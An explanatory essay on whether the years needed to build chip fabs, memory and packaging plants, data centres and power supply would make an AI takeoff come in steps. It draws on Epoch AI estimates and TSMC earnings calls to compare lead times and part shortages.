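# Whether chip factory build times would make AI takeoff happen in steps

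## What a stepwise takeoff is and what could cause one

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from helping with AI research to driving it, and its capabilities rise far beyond human level. A stepwise takeoff would come in repeated bursts of fast growth, separated by flat stretches of much slower growth. The case for expecting steps is that developers can improve AI software in months, while the factories that make AI chips take years to build. Whether takeoff happens in steps matters to anyone who hopes to use a flat stretch to prepare for the next burst.

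Forecasts of takeoff usually measure progress by compute, the computing power available to train, test and run AI models. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains from better software, which puts both on one scale. If a company doubles its stock of chips and its researchers find a method that gets the same result with a third of the calculations, its effective compute rises sixfold.

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time, while building a new chip factory takes years. In 2023 the blog Astral Codex Ten described why sceptics of a fast takeoff think such delays matter, while explaining a model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. If a developer could suddenly run 100 million AI researchers, the sceptics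 argue, the first few thousand would do all the work that existing hardware allows, and progress would then stall until a long training run ended or a new chip factory opened. If this kept happening, progress would come in steps. Believers in a fast takeoff reply that some of those AIs would be working on faster ways to build factories. The two sides therefore disagree about whether some tasks would hold up the whole process however much thinking went into the rest.

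Davidson's central estimate was about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A chip factory takes roughly as long to go from the start of construction to full output. A factory ordered at the beginning of such a takeoff would contribute little until near its end, so the takeoff would rely mostly on chips and factories that companies had ordered beforehand.

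### From a fab order to a running model

The chain begins with an order for a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A leading-edge fab costs $10–25 billion, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Such a fab contains hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, which perform thousands of process steps on each wafer in almost dust-free air.

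The lead time is the time from deciding to build capacity to its first useful output. The ramp is the period after that, when a new plant goes from first output to full output. C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts" (TSMC, 2026).

Once the fab is running, production takes weeks rather than years. Each finished 12-inch wafer yields dozens of usable AI processors. These need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data to the processor fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in their own plants. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and HBM in one unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the two lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot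 make the connections dense enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes in its supply estimates that a processor wafer is complete about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

The chip then needs a building with power and cooling. One large example, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion including equipment, takes about two years to build, and needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Builders can put up a data centre while its chips are still in production, so the two delays partly overlap. After the roof is complete, they still have to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network before the data centre can start operating. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this stage where it lacks direct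 evidence.

In the last stage, training, the developer runs the chips for weeks or months to produce a new model. Training the original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month. Developers can use the extra computing power for larger models and more experiments, so a faster data centre does not necessarily shorten the wait for the next leading model.

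Every chip that reaches a data centre joins the installed stock, which is all the AI chips in working order at a given time, not just those made that year.

### Four shapes of growth

On an ordinary chart, anything that doubles every year looks flat for a while and then rises steeply, even though its growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

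Four patterns of growth look different on such a chart. Smooth growth is a straight line. Slower growth is a line that becomes less steep and does not recover its old slope. Waves are a line whose slope rises and falls around a trend but never comes close to zero. Steps are a line that alternates between nearly level stretches and steep climbs.

The invented paths below all multiply compute by 64 in six years.

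| Shape | Growth factor in each of six years | Fastest year ÷ slowest year | Does the pattern repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | No bursts |
| Slower growth | 4, 2.5, 2, 1.6, 1.6, 1.25 | 3.2 | No |
| Waves | 2.5, 2, 1.6, 2.5, 2, 1.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Steps | 1, 1, 8, 1, 1, 8 | 8 | Yes |

Starting from 1 unit of compute, the smooth path doubles every year and reaches 64 after six years. The stepped path stays at 1 for two years, jumps to 8 in the third, stays at 8 for two more years and jumps to 64 in the sixth. The two paths are equal after years three and six, so an observer who checked only then could not tell them apart. After years two and five, the smooth path is four times higher, and the stepped path catches up within the next year.

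Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts slower growth, which can easily be mistaken for growth in steps. Its best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time of the next expansion. This would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster until around 2035, compared with around 2030 on the trend at the time. Nothing in the forecast makes compute level off and then rise sharply, as it would if growth came in steps.

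### A test for steps

The table suggests a working test for a stepwise takeoff. Each year's growth factor is compute at the end of the year divided by compute at the start. The test uses the ratio of the largest growth factor to the smallest, along with whether fast and slow years alternate more than once. The ratio alone is not enough, because the slower-growth path has a ratio of 3.2, twice that of the waves, only because it starts fast and ends slow.

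The exact threshold is arbitrary. A ratio of at least 4, with at least two bursts and a flat stretch between them, picks out the steps in the table, but so would a ratio of 6. The result also depends on when each twelve-month window starts. If the eightfold burst begins in July and ends the following June, each of the two calendar years gets a growth factor of about 2.8 (the square root of 8), and the ratio falls from 8 to 2.8 although the burst is the same. Sliding the twelve-month window along the curve avoids this. With shorter windows, ordinary product launches start to look like bursts. For example, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records, partly because the newer chips were more powerful.

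Whether growth looks stepped also depends on what one measures. The clearest steps in current data are in the record for the largest single AI data centre, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the record to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit) in July 2026. It expected the next records to be 2.0 million in October 2027 and 3.5 million six weeks later. But it also projected that three other sites would reach about a million each by mid-November 2026, so total capacity would keep growing while the record stayed the same. Sites or extensions that Epoch AI had not found might also set new records in between.

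Worldwide additions look much less stepwise. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The earlier annual multiple is 2.4 times the later one, and the pace changed only once, so the pattern fits slower growth rather than steps. Signs of a further dip are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that they may reflect a lull between chip generations.

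The installed stock is smoother still, because it can grow substantially even when chip production is flat. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which means that companies added two units of compute for every one they had at the start of the year. If they had added the same amount in 2026 and retired no old chips, the stock would still have grown from three units to five, a rise of two thirds. Better software would add to this growth. If software gains double effective compute every year, the stepped path in the table grows by factors of 2, 2, 16, 2, 2 and 16. Effective compute then grows every year, although the factor in fast years is still 8 times the factor in slow years.

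### Four candidate causes

One possible cause of steps is that chipmaking capacity arrives in large lumps. A half-built fab makes no chips, so each plant adds nothing for years and then a great deal. Whether the step is noticeable depends on how large the addition is compared with the capacity already running. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from TSMC's October earnings call that the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. It planned 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six more abroad. One newly announced fab is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, and another, in Arizona, in the third quarter of 2027. If some 18 plants of similar size open on scattered dates, each adds only about a twentieth of the new capacity, and total capacity grows fairly smoothly.

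However, the plants' opening dates might not be scattered if firms invest at the same time. Wei told analysts that TSMC checks demand with its customers and with its customers' customers. Rival chipmakers and memory makers can watch the same buyers, decide to expand in the same year and open their plants together several years later. Spending can also change sharply. TSMC invested $101 billion over the three years before 2026, and in April it expected to spend close to $56 billion in 2026 alone. The chip industry's long record of alternating shortage and glut, known as the silicon cycle, suggests that firms could bunch their investments in this way. The buyers of compute could also act at the same time. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in stages of perhaps tenfold, looking at the returns from each before they pay for the next. If most of them paused at the same stage, growth would pause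 too.

Steps could also come from relieving one scarce part after another. An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets total output at a given moment. If there is enough packaging for 100 chips, memory for 120 and processors for 300, output is 100. Doubling the packaging raises output only to 120, because memory then becomes the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, memory replaced it during 2025, and processor wafers should become a more serious limit over the next few years. Yet newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, so this change of bottleneck left no flat stretch in the yearly figures. A flat stretch would appear only if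 the next scarce part had little spare supply and its production was slow to expand.

The remaining possible cause is feedback loops that start at different times. In a feedback loop, AI improves something that makes AI better, whether software, chip technology or chip production. If the software loop ran out before the chip production loop started, progress would be flat in between, as in the "bumpy" scenario of Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) describes a longer version, in which compute growth slows markedly from about 2032 and surges again once robots build robots. One commenter objected that chipmakers would foresee the shortage and build for it. The post also gives even odds that takeoff comes before the slowdown, which would mean no such pause. Both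 scenarios have only two bursts and one flat stretch, the minimum for a repeating pattern.

Delay alone is not on this list, although it is what first makes most people expect steps. A fab that takes four years to deliver makes supply late, but chips can still arrive steadily if the orders were steady. Explaining this fully requires tracing orders and deliveries year by year, with realistic figures for each delay.

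## Measuring how long new capacity takes to build

Published lead times for a leading-edge fab range from little more than a year to seven years. Much of that spread arises because people start and stop counting at different events. A lead-time table is therefore only useful if every row lists its start and end events.

| Clock starts when | Clock stops at | Time for a leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
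| Engineers begin developing a new manufacturing process | High-volume production | 5–7 years (TSMC) |
| Investors credibly commit to the fab | Some point between first chips and full output | 4–5 years (Epoch AI) |
| Construction starts | Full output | 3–5 years (TSMC) |
| Construction starts | Start of volume production | 2–3 years (TSMC) |
| TSMC announces the fab | Start of volume production | 14–21 months (Tainan, October 2026) |

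The 3–5 years is the sum of Wei's figures for building and ramping. Wei did not define "build", and the table is based on the assumption that it includes installing the machines. If it means only constructing the building, the times in both construction rows are too short, perhaps by a year.

The longest figure comes from TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, where Wei applied it to A14, the process that will follow the company's current 2-nanometre one. (Chipmakers name each generation after a smaller size, so 2-nanometre chips are newer than 3-nanometre ones.) The relevant delay for a takeoff is the time between a jump in demand and the arrival of extra chips. An established chipmaker develops its next process whether or not demand jumps, so development time mostly doesn't count towards this delay. It does count for a newcomer and for a chip designer that wants to change manufacturers. Wei estimates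 that changing manufacturers takes about five years, because the designer has to learn the new process and make test chips before the manufacturer prepares capacity.

The best starting point is therefore the decision to spend the money, and the best end point is the first volume production, with the ramp recorded in a separate column. However, companies rarely publish the date of the decision and instead issue a press release.

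### Counting from the press release

On 15 October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with production to start in the first half of 2028. That is 14 to 21 months after the announcement, well below the two to three years Wei had quoted in April. On the same April call, TSMC had announced a different 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production to start in the first half of 2027. Counting from the announcement gives that fab a lead time of 8 to 15 months, which is not believable for a leading-edge fab built from nothing. If Wei's usual two to three years apply, work on it started between early 2024 and mid-2025, long before TSMC told investors about it.

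It is harder to tell when work on the October fab began. The same rule would put the start between early 2025 and mid-2026. But two days after the announcement, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reported that TSMC had yet to build the fab, and that the city government would help arrange water and power and speed up the administrative procedures for construction. So this may be a quick project rather than one that started long before it was announced. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) adds that neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed the fab's cost or capacity. If the fab is small, it would be quicker to equip. Until the construction dates are public, 14 to 21 months is best read as the shortest lead time the evidence allows.

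A press release can also come too early to mark the start of a build. In July TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would "probably" pay for four or more plants. Analysts asked twice for a timetable, and Wei replied that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers' demand. Measuring build time from that announcement would include any months in which TSMC chose to wait. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 on an earlier stage of the same expansion. The first Arizona fab had been in commercial production since late 2024, builders had started on the third, and TSMC was applying for a permit for the fourth. Permit applications, land contracts and the start of construction are better starting points than announcements, because each requires the company to act.

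### The stages of a fab

A fab project begins with land and permits. For a 2-nanometre fab in Tainan's Anding District, TSMC's construction team visited the mayor in late 2025, and the city was confident that it could hand over the site within three months, according to Newtalk. The two sides signed the land contract in June 2026, and TSMC had started building by October. In the United States, federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI's essay on lead times. Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate. A company can also apply for permits before it has raised the money, which shortens the wait after funding.

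The next stages are the shell, or outer building, and then the clean room inside it. They have to happen in this order because the clean room needs a sealed building and the machines need a working clean room. US fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct.

The machines take around 12 to 18 months to arrive, but the chipmaker can order them while the building is going up. Suppose the building takes 24 months and the machines take 15. If the company orders the machines in month 9, they arrive just as the clean room is ready, whereas waiting until the building is finished would delay their arrival to month 39. TSMC says it prepares capacity with its toolmakers well in advance, so adding up the stages as if they ran one after another would overstate its lead times.

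Installation and qualification come next. Qualification means running test wafers until enough of the chips on them work. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, for example, construction was complete by April 2026, and the company was moving in and installing machines in October. Volume production should start in the third quarter of 2027, at least 14 months after the building was finished.

For a new process the order is similar, but trial production takes up more of the schedule. TSMC is constructing four buildings for A14 in Taichung, Taiwan. 권 (2026), in *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축*, reports that the first should be complete in April 2027 and then begin trial production, with the second following in October and the whole site in 2028. Volume production of A14 is also due in 2028. Engineers can test wafers in one building while another is still under construction. Construction is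 about six months ahead of the original plan, which gives some idea of how much a chipmaker can shorten a schedule.

### First wafers and full output

Outside estimates most easily miss the ramp stage, because companies announce the start of volume production and newspapers report it as the opening of the fab. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its share of TSMC's wafer revenue was too small to register in the first quarter of 2026, then reached 3% in the second quarter and, according to 张, 8% in the third. TSMC expects yearly capacity for this family of processes to more than double in 2027, so the ramp will still be under way two years after volume production began.

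Revenue is an imperfect measure of a ramp because it trails production by the weeks a wafer spends in the fab, and these figures combine several plants in two cities. A fab using an established process such as 3-nanometre may also ramp faster than one introducing a new process.

If a fab's output climbs evenly from zero to its maximum over 18 months, the fab makes half as many wafers in that period as it would at full output. A forecast that assumes full output from the first day therefore overestimates production by nine months' worth of full output. For many purposes, forecasters can correct this by assuming the fab opens nine months later, but that hides how gradually the new supply arrives.

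Upgrading an existing fab avoids much of this. Epoch AI allows about two years, with 12 to 18 months for the machines and the rest for installing them and raising the yield. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines it already owns to 3-nanometre work, which may be quicker still. But each converted machine stops making 5-nanometre chips, so total output rises less than 3-nanometre output does.

### Taiwan and the United States

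Epoch AI gives an expected construction time of around three years for TSMC's Arizona fab, compared with 14 to 21 months from announcement to production in Tainan. The two figures cover different periods, so they exaggerate the gap, but there are still good reasons to think Taiwan is faster.

The clearest difference is in what happens before construction. A city that can promise a site within three months saves a great deal of time compared with a country where an environmental review could last years. Tainan's officials say they began solving the usual shortages of land, water, power and workers before generative AI created the present demand. A new fab there also has experienced staff close by, because TSMC has finished 20 wafer, packaging and testing plants in the city, with more than 11,300 direct jobs. Toolmakers have opened offices near the Taichung site. By contrast, *US chip factory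 buildout faces possible delays* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a US shortage of skilled workers that could approach 157,000 by 2030 and slow the construction of new fabs.

Some of the apparent delay in America is TSMC's choice. The company gives its newest processes priority for land in Taiwan because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams there. Arizona will begin making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, almost five years after Taiwan did, but that gap reflects the order in which TSMC builds its plants, not how long an American fab takes to build.

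The gap may also be closing. Wei said in April that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and was much more confident about its progress there than a year earlier. Since then, the company has moved the start of production at its second fab there forward slightly, from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter of that year. Either way, Taiwan's lead times matter more for worldwide supply over the next few years, because TSMC is building most of its new plants in Taiwan.

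### Data centres and power

Build times for data centres also depend on when the clock starts and stops. Epoch AI times the largest American sites from the start of construction until they reach one gigawatt of power, using satellite images, permits and company statements. It records the earliest date at which a site should have reached each milestone, so its build times tend to be underestimates. They also exclude the search for land and the negotiations over power. On this basis, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch AI tracks.

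The best-known fast build is Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI completed in 122 days. A data centre of that size normally takes one to two years. xAI saved time by using a disused appliance factory in Memphis instead of constructing a new building, and by generating power on site instead of relying wholly on the grid. The 122 days are therefore a fair measure of how fast a determined company can fill an existing building with chips, but a poor guide to how long a site takes if it needs a new building and a gigawatt of power.

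At the other extreme is Hyperion, a planned Meta data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts. In 2025 Epoch AI expected it in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. But large data centres open in phases, and chips in the first building can run while the last is still being built. At OpenAI's Abilene site, the developer Crusoe aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. By April 2026 the site had 0.3 gigawatts in operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Measuring build time only to first operation would count Abilene as finished with a quarter of its planned power.

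Power supply can also delay new capacity. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, but that connecting a large new source of electricity to the grid takes more than five. A data centre can avoid that wait by putting gas turbines on site, or by choosing a state such as Texas, which Epoch AI says has plentiful gas and lighter regulation.

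The builder then has to wait for turbines instead. Turbine makers are wary of expanding because they did so heavily in the early 2000s, when demand for electricity seemed about to soar, and some nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. The essay argues that higher prices could persuade them to expand again. Generating equipment is only about 7% of a data centre's cost, while chips are 60–70% and lose most of their value within three years, so an owner might sensibly pay double for turbines to keep the chips from sitting idle. The grid may also have more room than the queue suggests. A Duke University study cited in the essay found that 76 gigawatts of spare capacity would become available if data centres cut their demand for about 22 hours a year.

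If higher prices can shorten the wait for power, five years is too pessimistic as a standard build time for data centres. Two to three years seems more reasonable for a site that needs a new power plant, provided that work on the data centre and the plant starts at the same time.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI combined such figures in 2025 to estimate how lead times grow with the size of the investment. These lead times run from planning a new AI model to deploying it, so they cover more than construction. Each row gives the main obstacle for a single AI developer at a given level of spending on compute.

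| Main obstacle | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

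A developer can rent a few hundred chips from a cloud company within days. Tens of thousands have to be bought, and Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips when it expanded one of its clusters. Epoch AI reasons that at a scale of $300 billion, existing fabs could not make enough chips, so new ones would be needed. It estimates that these would take four to five years, with roughly three for construction and the rest for permits and other preparation.

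The table gives two to three years for very large data centres, but the text gives one to three, probably because the table puts data centres and power plants in one row and the text gives two to three years for a power plant alone. The table is right for a site that needs its own power plant, since the site can't run until the slower project is finished, but the text is the better guide where power is already available.

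The lead time rises from nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, which is four orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI derives its rule of about a year per tenfold increase from this range. The rise is very uneven, though, because the single tenfold step from upgrading a fab to building a new one adds two to three years.

Epoch AI then applied the rule to OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but longer lead times push the date back to about 2035. A trillion dollars is only 1.8 orders of magnitude more than $15 billion, so adding one year per order of magnitude would move the date to about 2032. Epoch AI's date is later because its delays accumulate as the stock of compute grows. Investors would expand in stages and wait for the returns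 from each, so a longer lead time also postpones every later decision.

Epoch AI has several doubts about its own forecast. Investors might learn to judge returns before a model is deployed, for example from better benchmarks, instead of having to wait. Enough money or political will could shorten lead times, as may have happened with Colossus, and so might automation. Epoch AI also says that lead times might grow by four months for each tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", which seems inconsistent with the full year it uses elsewhere. But it may also have overlooked bottlenecks, such as training enough construction workers, that would make the slowdown worse. It is confident that growth will slow but much less sure by how much. The forecast is for a developer's total compute. Developers could keep increasing the compute behind their largest training runs fivefold a year for another year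 or two by giving training a larger share of the total.

### Checking the forecast

Growth has not slowed so far. OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, three times as much as the year before, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since the launch of Colossus, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Worldwide investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year.

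These figures measure different things, and none exactly matches what Epoch AI projected, which was the dollar value of one developer's compute. OpenAI's figure also comes from a memo meant to persuade investors that the company was ahead of Anthropic. Still, all the figures exceed the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI started from, before any slowdown.

They do not refute the forecast, because it depends most on the jump to new fabs, which has yet to come. Developers achieved this growth by buying chips and building data centres, which take three years or less. The 3-nanometre fabs that TSMC has announced since April will start production only in 2027 and 2028, and will then need time to ramp up.

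Epoch AI's assumption that a developer would grow until it needed a new fab and then wait four to five years already looks too pessimistic. TSMC is building fabs now, based on its customers' combined forecasts, so part of the wait will be over before any one developer reaches $300 billion. In July the company raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. How much waiting this saves depends on how far TSMC trusts its customers' forecasts. Wei told analysts that every customer gives an honest figure but that the figures cannot all be right when added together, so TSMC makes its own judgement. On the same call, Wei said the gap between demand and supply was very big and that he expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip on the way.

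## Finding which part limits the supply of AI chips

The scarcest part limits how many AI chips can be made, so a new fab for processors, which chipmakers call logic, increases the supply only if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging are also available. To find the scarcest part, analysts convert the supply of each part into the number of chips it could complete.

Suppose in one year there is enough logic for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million and HBM for 6 million. HBM then limits output to 6 million. The table compares what happens if a memory plant for another 5 million chips opens before or after a packaging plant for another 4 million.

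| What opens (figures in millions of chips a year) | Logic | Packaging | HBM | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory plant first | 10 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Packaging plant second | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Packaging plant first | 10 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory plant second | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The order in which the two plants open affects how steadily chip output rises. If the memory plant opens first, output rises from 6 to 8 million, where packaging becomes the limit, and then to 10 million when the packaging plant opens. If the packaging plant opens first, output stays at 6 million until the memory plant opens, then jumps to 10 million. Suppliers have a reason to expand production of the scarcest part first, since it earns the best price, but that capacity may also take the longest to build.

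The number of AI chips that a given supply of parts can make changes with each new design. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM and its later B300 carries 288, so memory for 6 million H200s is enough for only 2.9 million B300s. Each B300 is more powerful, which makes up for some or all of the drop in numbers. A failed package also wastes the processor and memory already attached to it, so a more reliable packaging line produces more working chips from the same supply of processors, memory and packaging capacity.

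### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most detailed public attempt to find which part limits the supply of AI chips. To estimate demand for each part, Epoch AI starts with quarterly sales of AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, adds chips that were made but not yet sold, and shifts the totals back to the weeks when production used the parts. It then multiplies the number of each type of chip by the amount of each part it contains. To estimate supply, it divides TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers by an estimated price per wafer, takes packaging capacity from analysts' year-end figures, and infers total HBM sales from the suppliers' revenue and market shares. Dividing demand by supply gives the share of each supply that the four designers used.

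| Quarter | Share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity | Share of world HBM sales |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| October–December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The supply of logic was much less constrained. In data published in May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the four AI designers used about 11% of leading-edge logic in 2025. Its other estimates for that year range from 10% to 12%. The 12% figure is an earlier estimate that assumed a longer production time. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers combined. Phone and PC chips took most of the rest, so an AI designer could get more logic by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new fab.

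A share near 100% for AI designers is stronger evidence of a shortage in packaging than in HBM. Epoch AI measures their share of packaging capacity, so idle lines would lower it. For HBM, it measures their share of sales, which leaves out memory makers' idle capacity. If AI designers were the only buyers of HBM, their share would be 100% even in a glut. Part of the rise in their HBM share in 2025 came from other buyers leaving the market. US export controls cut off Chinese customers at the end of 2024, after a rush in which Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million HBM stacks in December.

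The buyers' behaviour is more convincing evidence that memory has become the limit. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines inside them. The date when memory replaced packaging as the limit is less certain than the shift itself. Many of Epoch AI's simulations have the four designers using more packaging in early 2025 than existed, which shows how sensitive the quarterly figures are to assumptions about delays.

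The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. According to Epoch AI, memory grew from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. But a part's cost does not show whether it is the bottleneck, since packaging made up only 18% of component spending in 2024, when it began to limit output.

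These figures also contain a warning about future growth. The designers spent 2.6 times as much on HBM in 2025 as in 2024, although the whole HBM market grew only 1.9-fold, from $18 billion to $35 billion. They made up the difference by raising their share of the market from about 66% to about 90%. They cannot do that again, because at most a tenth of the market remains. From 2026 on, the HBM available for their chips can grow only about as fast as total HBM production. (The figures are in dollars, so they include changes in price as well as in quantity.)

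### The shortages at the end of 2026

Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said relief would take so long because memory makers had built no new fabs for three or four years and had only recently started again. He said the new fabs would not be ready for meaningful numbers of machines until late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, memory makers are looking for any space they can find. Micron, for example, bought an existing fab from a Taiwanese company that makes older kinds of chips.

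Memory makers seem to have found a fair amount of space for new machines. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) summarises the July earnings call of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on wafers. When an analyst asked about 75% growth in ASML's memory business, the company said its customers were expanding production of both HBM and ordinary memory. Those machines must be going into existing buildings, so the lack of new fabs has not stopped memory supply from growing.

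HBM still needs packaging after the memory wafers are complete. Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) lists the first production dates of six plants for packaging chips or making substrates, the boards that carry finished chips.

| Plant | First production |
|---|---|
| Micron, Singapore | Early 2027 |
| Ibiden, first phase | Fiscal year 2027 |
| Amkor | 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Second half of 2029 |
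| Samsung | 2029 (press reports) |
| Xintec, a TSMC partner | 2029 (press reports) |

Micron broke ground on its plant in January 2025 and will reach first output about two years later. SK Hynix has postponed its Indiana plant by a year, so three of the six plants will produce nothing before 2029. But because the opening dates are spread out, the new capacity won't arrive all at once.

TSMC's own CoWoS lines remain the larger source of packaging for AI chips. Analysts estimate their capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000–110,000 expected at the end of 2026. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and should grow 1.4-fold in 2026. This is the kind of slower growth described earlier. If memory supply picks up, packaging could become the limit again.

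Spare logic capacity is also shrinking, because the newest AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of chips, takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. Twenty gigawatts of Rubin, roughly the total capacity Patel expected the United States to add in 2026, would need 1.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC was making about 400,000 a quarter at the end of 2025, so those 20 gigawatts would take more than two thirds of a year's output. If AI chips use that much of the supply, their makers have few other customers left to outbid. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026. The new 3-nanometre fabs in Tainan and Arizona will start adding capacity in 2027 and 2028.

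There is no comparable estimate of the share of the world's substrate supply that AI chips use. Epoch AI includes substrates only in a general category for auxiliary parts, which fell from 15% to about 10% of component costs. Ibiden reportedly plans four more buildings in Japan for after 2030, which suggests that it expects demand to last but gives little evidence of whether substrates are limiting output now.

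### Lithography machines

Patel expects the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to replace all these shortages as the main limit on chip production by 2028 or 2029. Advanced logic and memory fabs both need these machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML makes them. In March, Patel said ASML could build about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and, even with a very aggressive expansion, only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030.

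Patel estimates how many EUV machines are needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips by counting how many times the wafers pass through a machine. Each 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin chips need 1.1 million. The gigawatt also requires about 6,000 wafers at 5 nanometres and 170,000 memory wafers, which bring the total to roughly 2 million passes. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year. Producing a gigawatt of AI chips every year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

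The world had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. ASML's production through 2030 would bring the total to about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of chips a year if AI used all of them. This is an upper limit, since phones, PCs and ordinary servers need the machines too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the machines.

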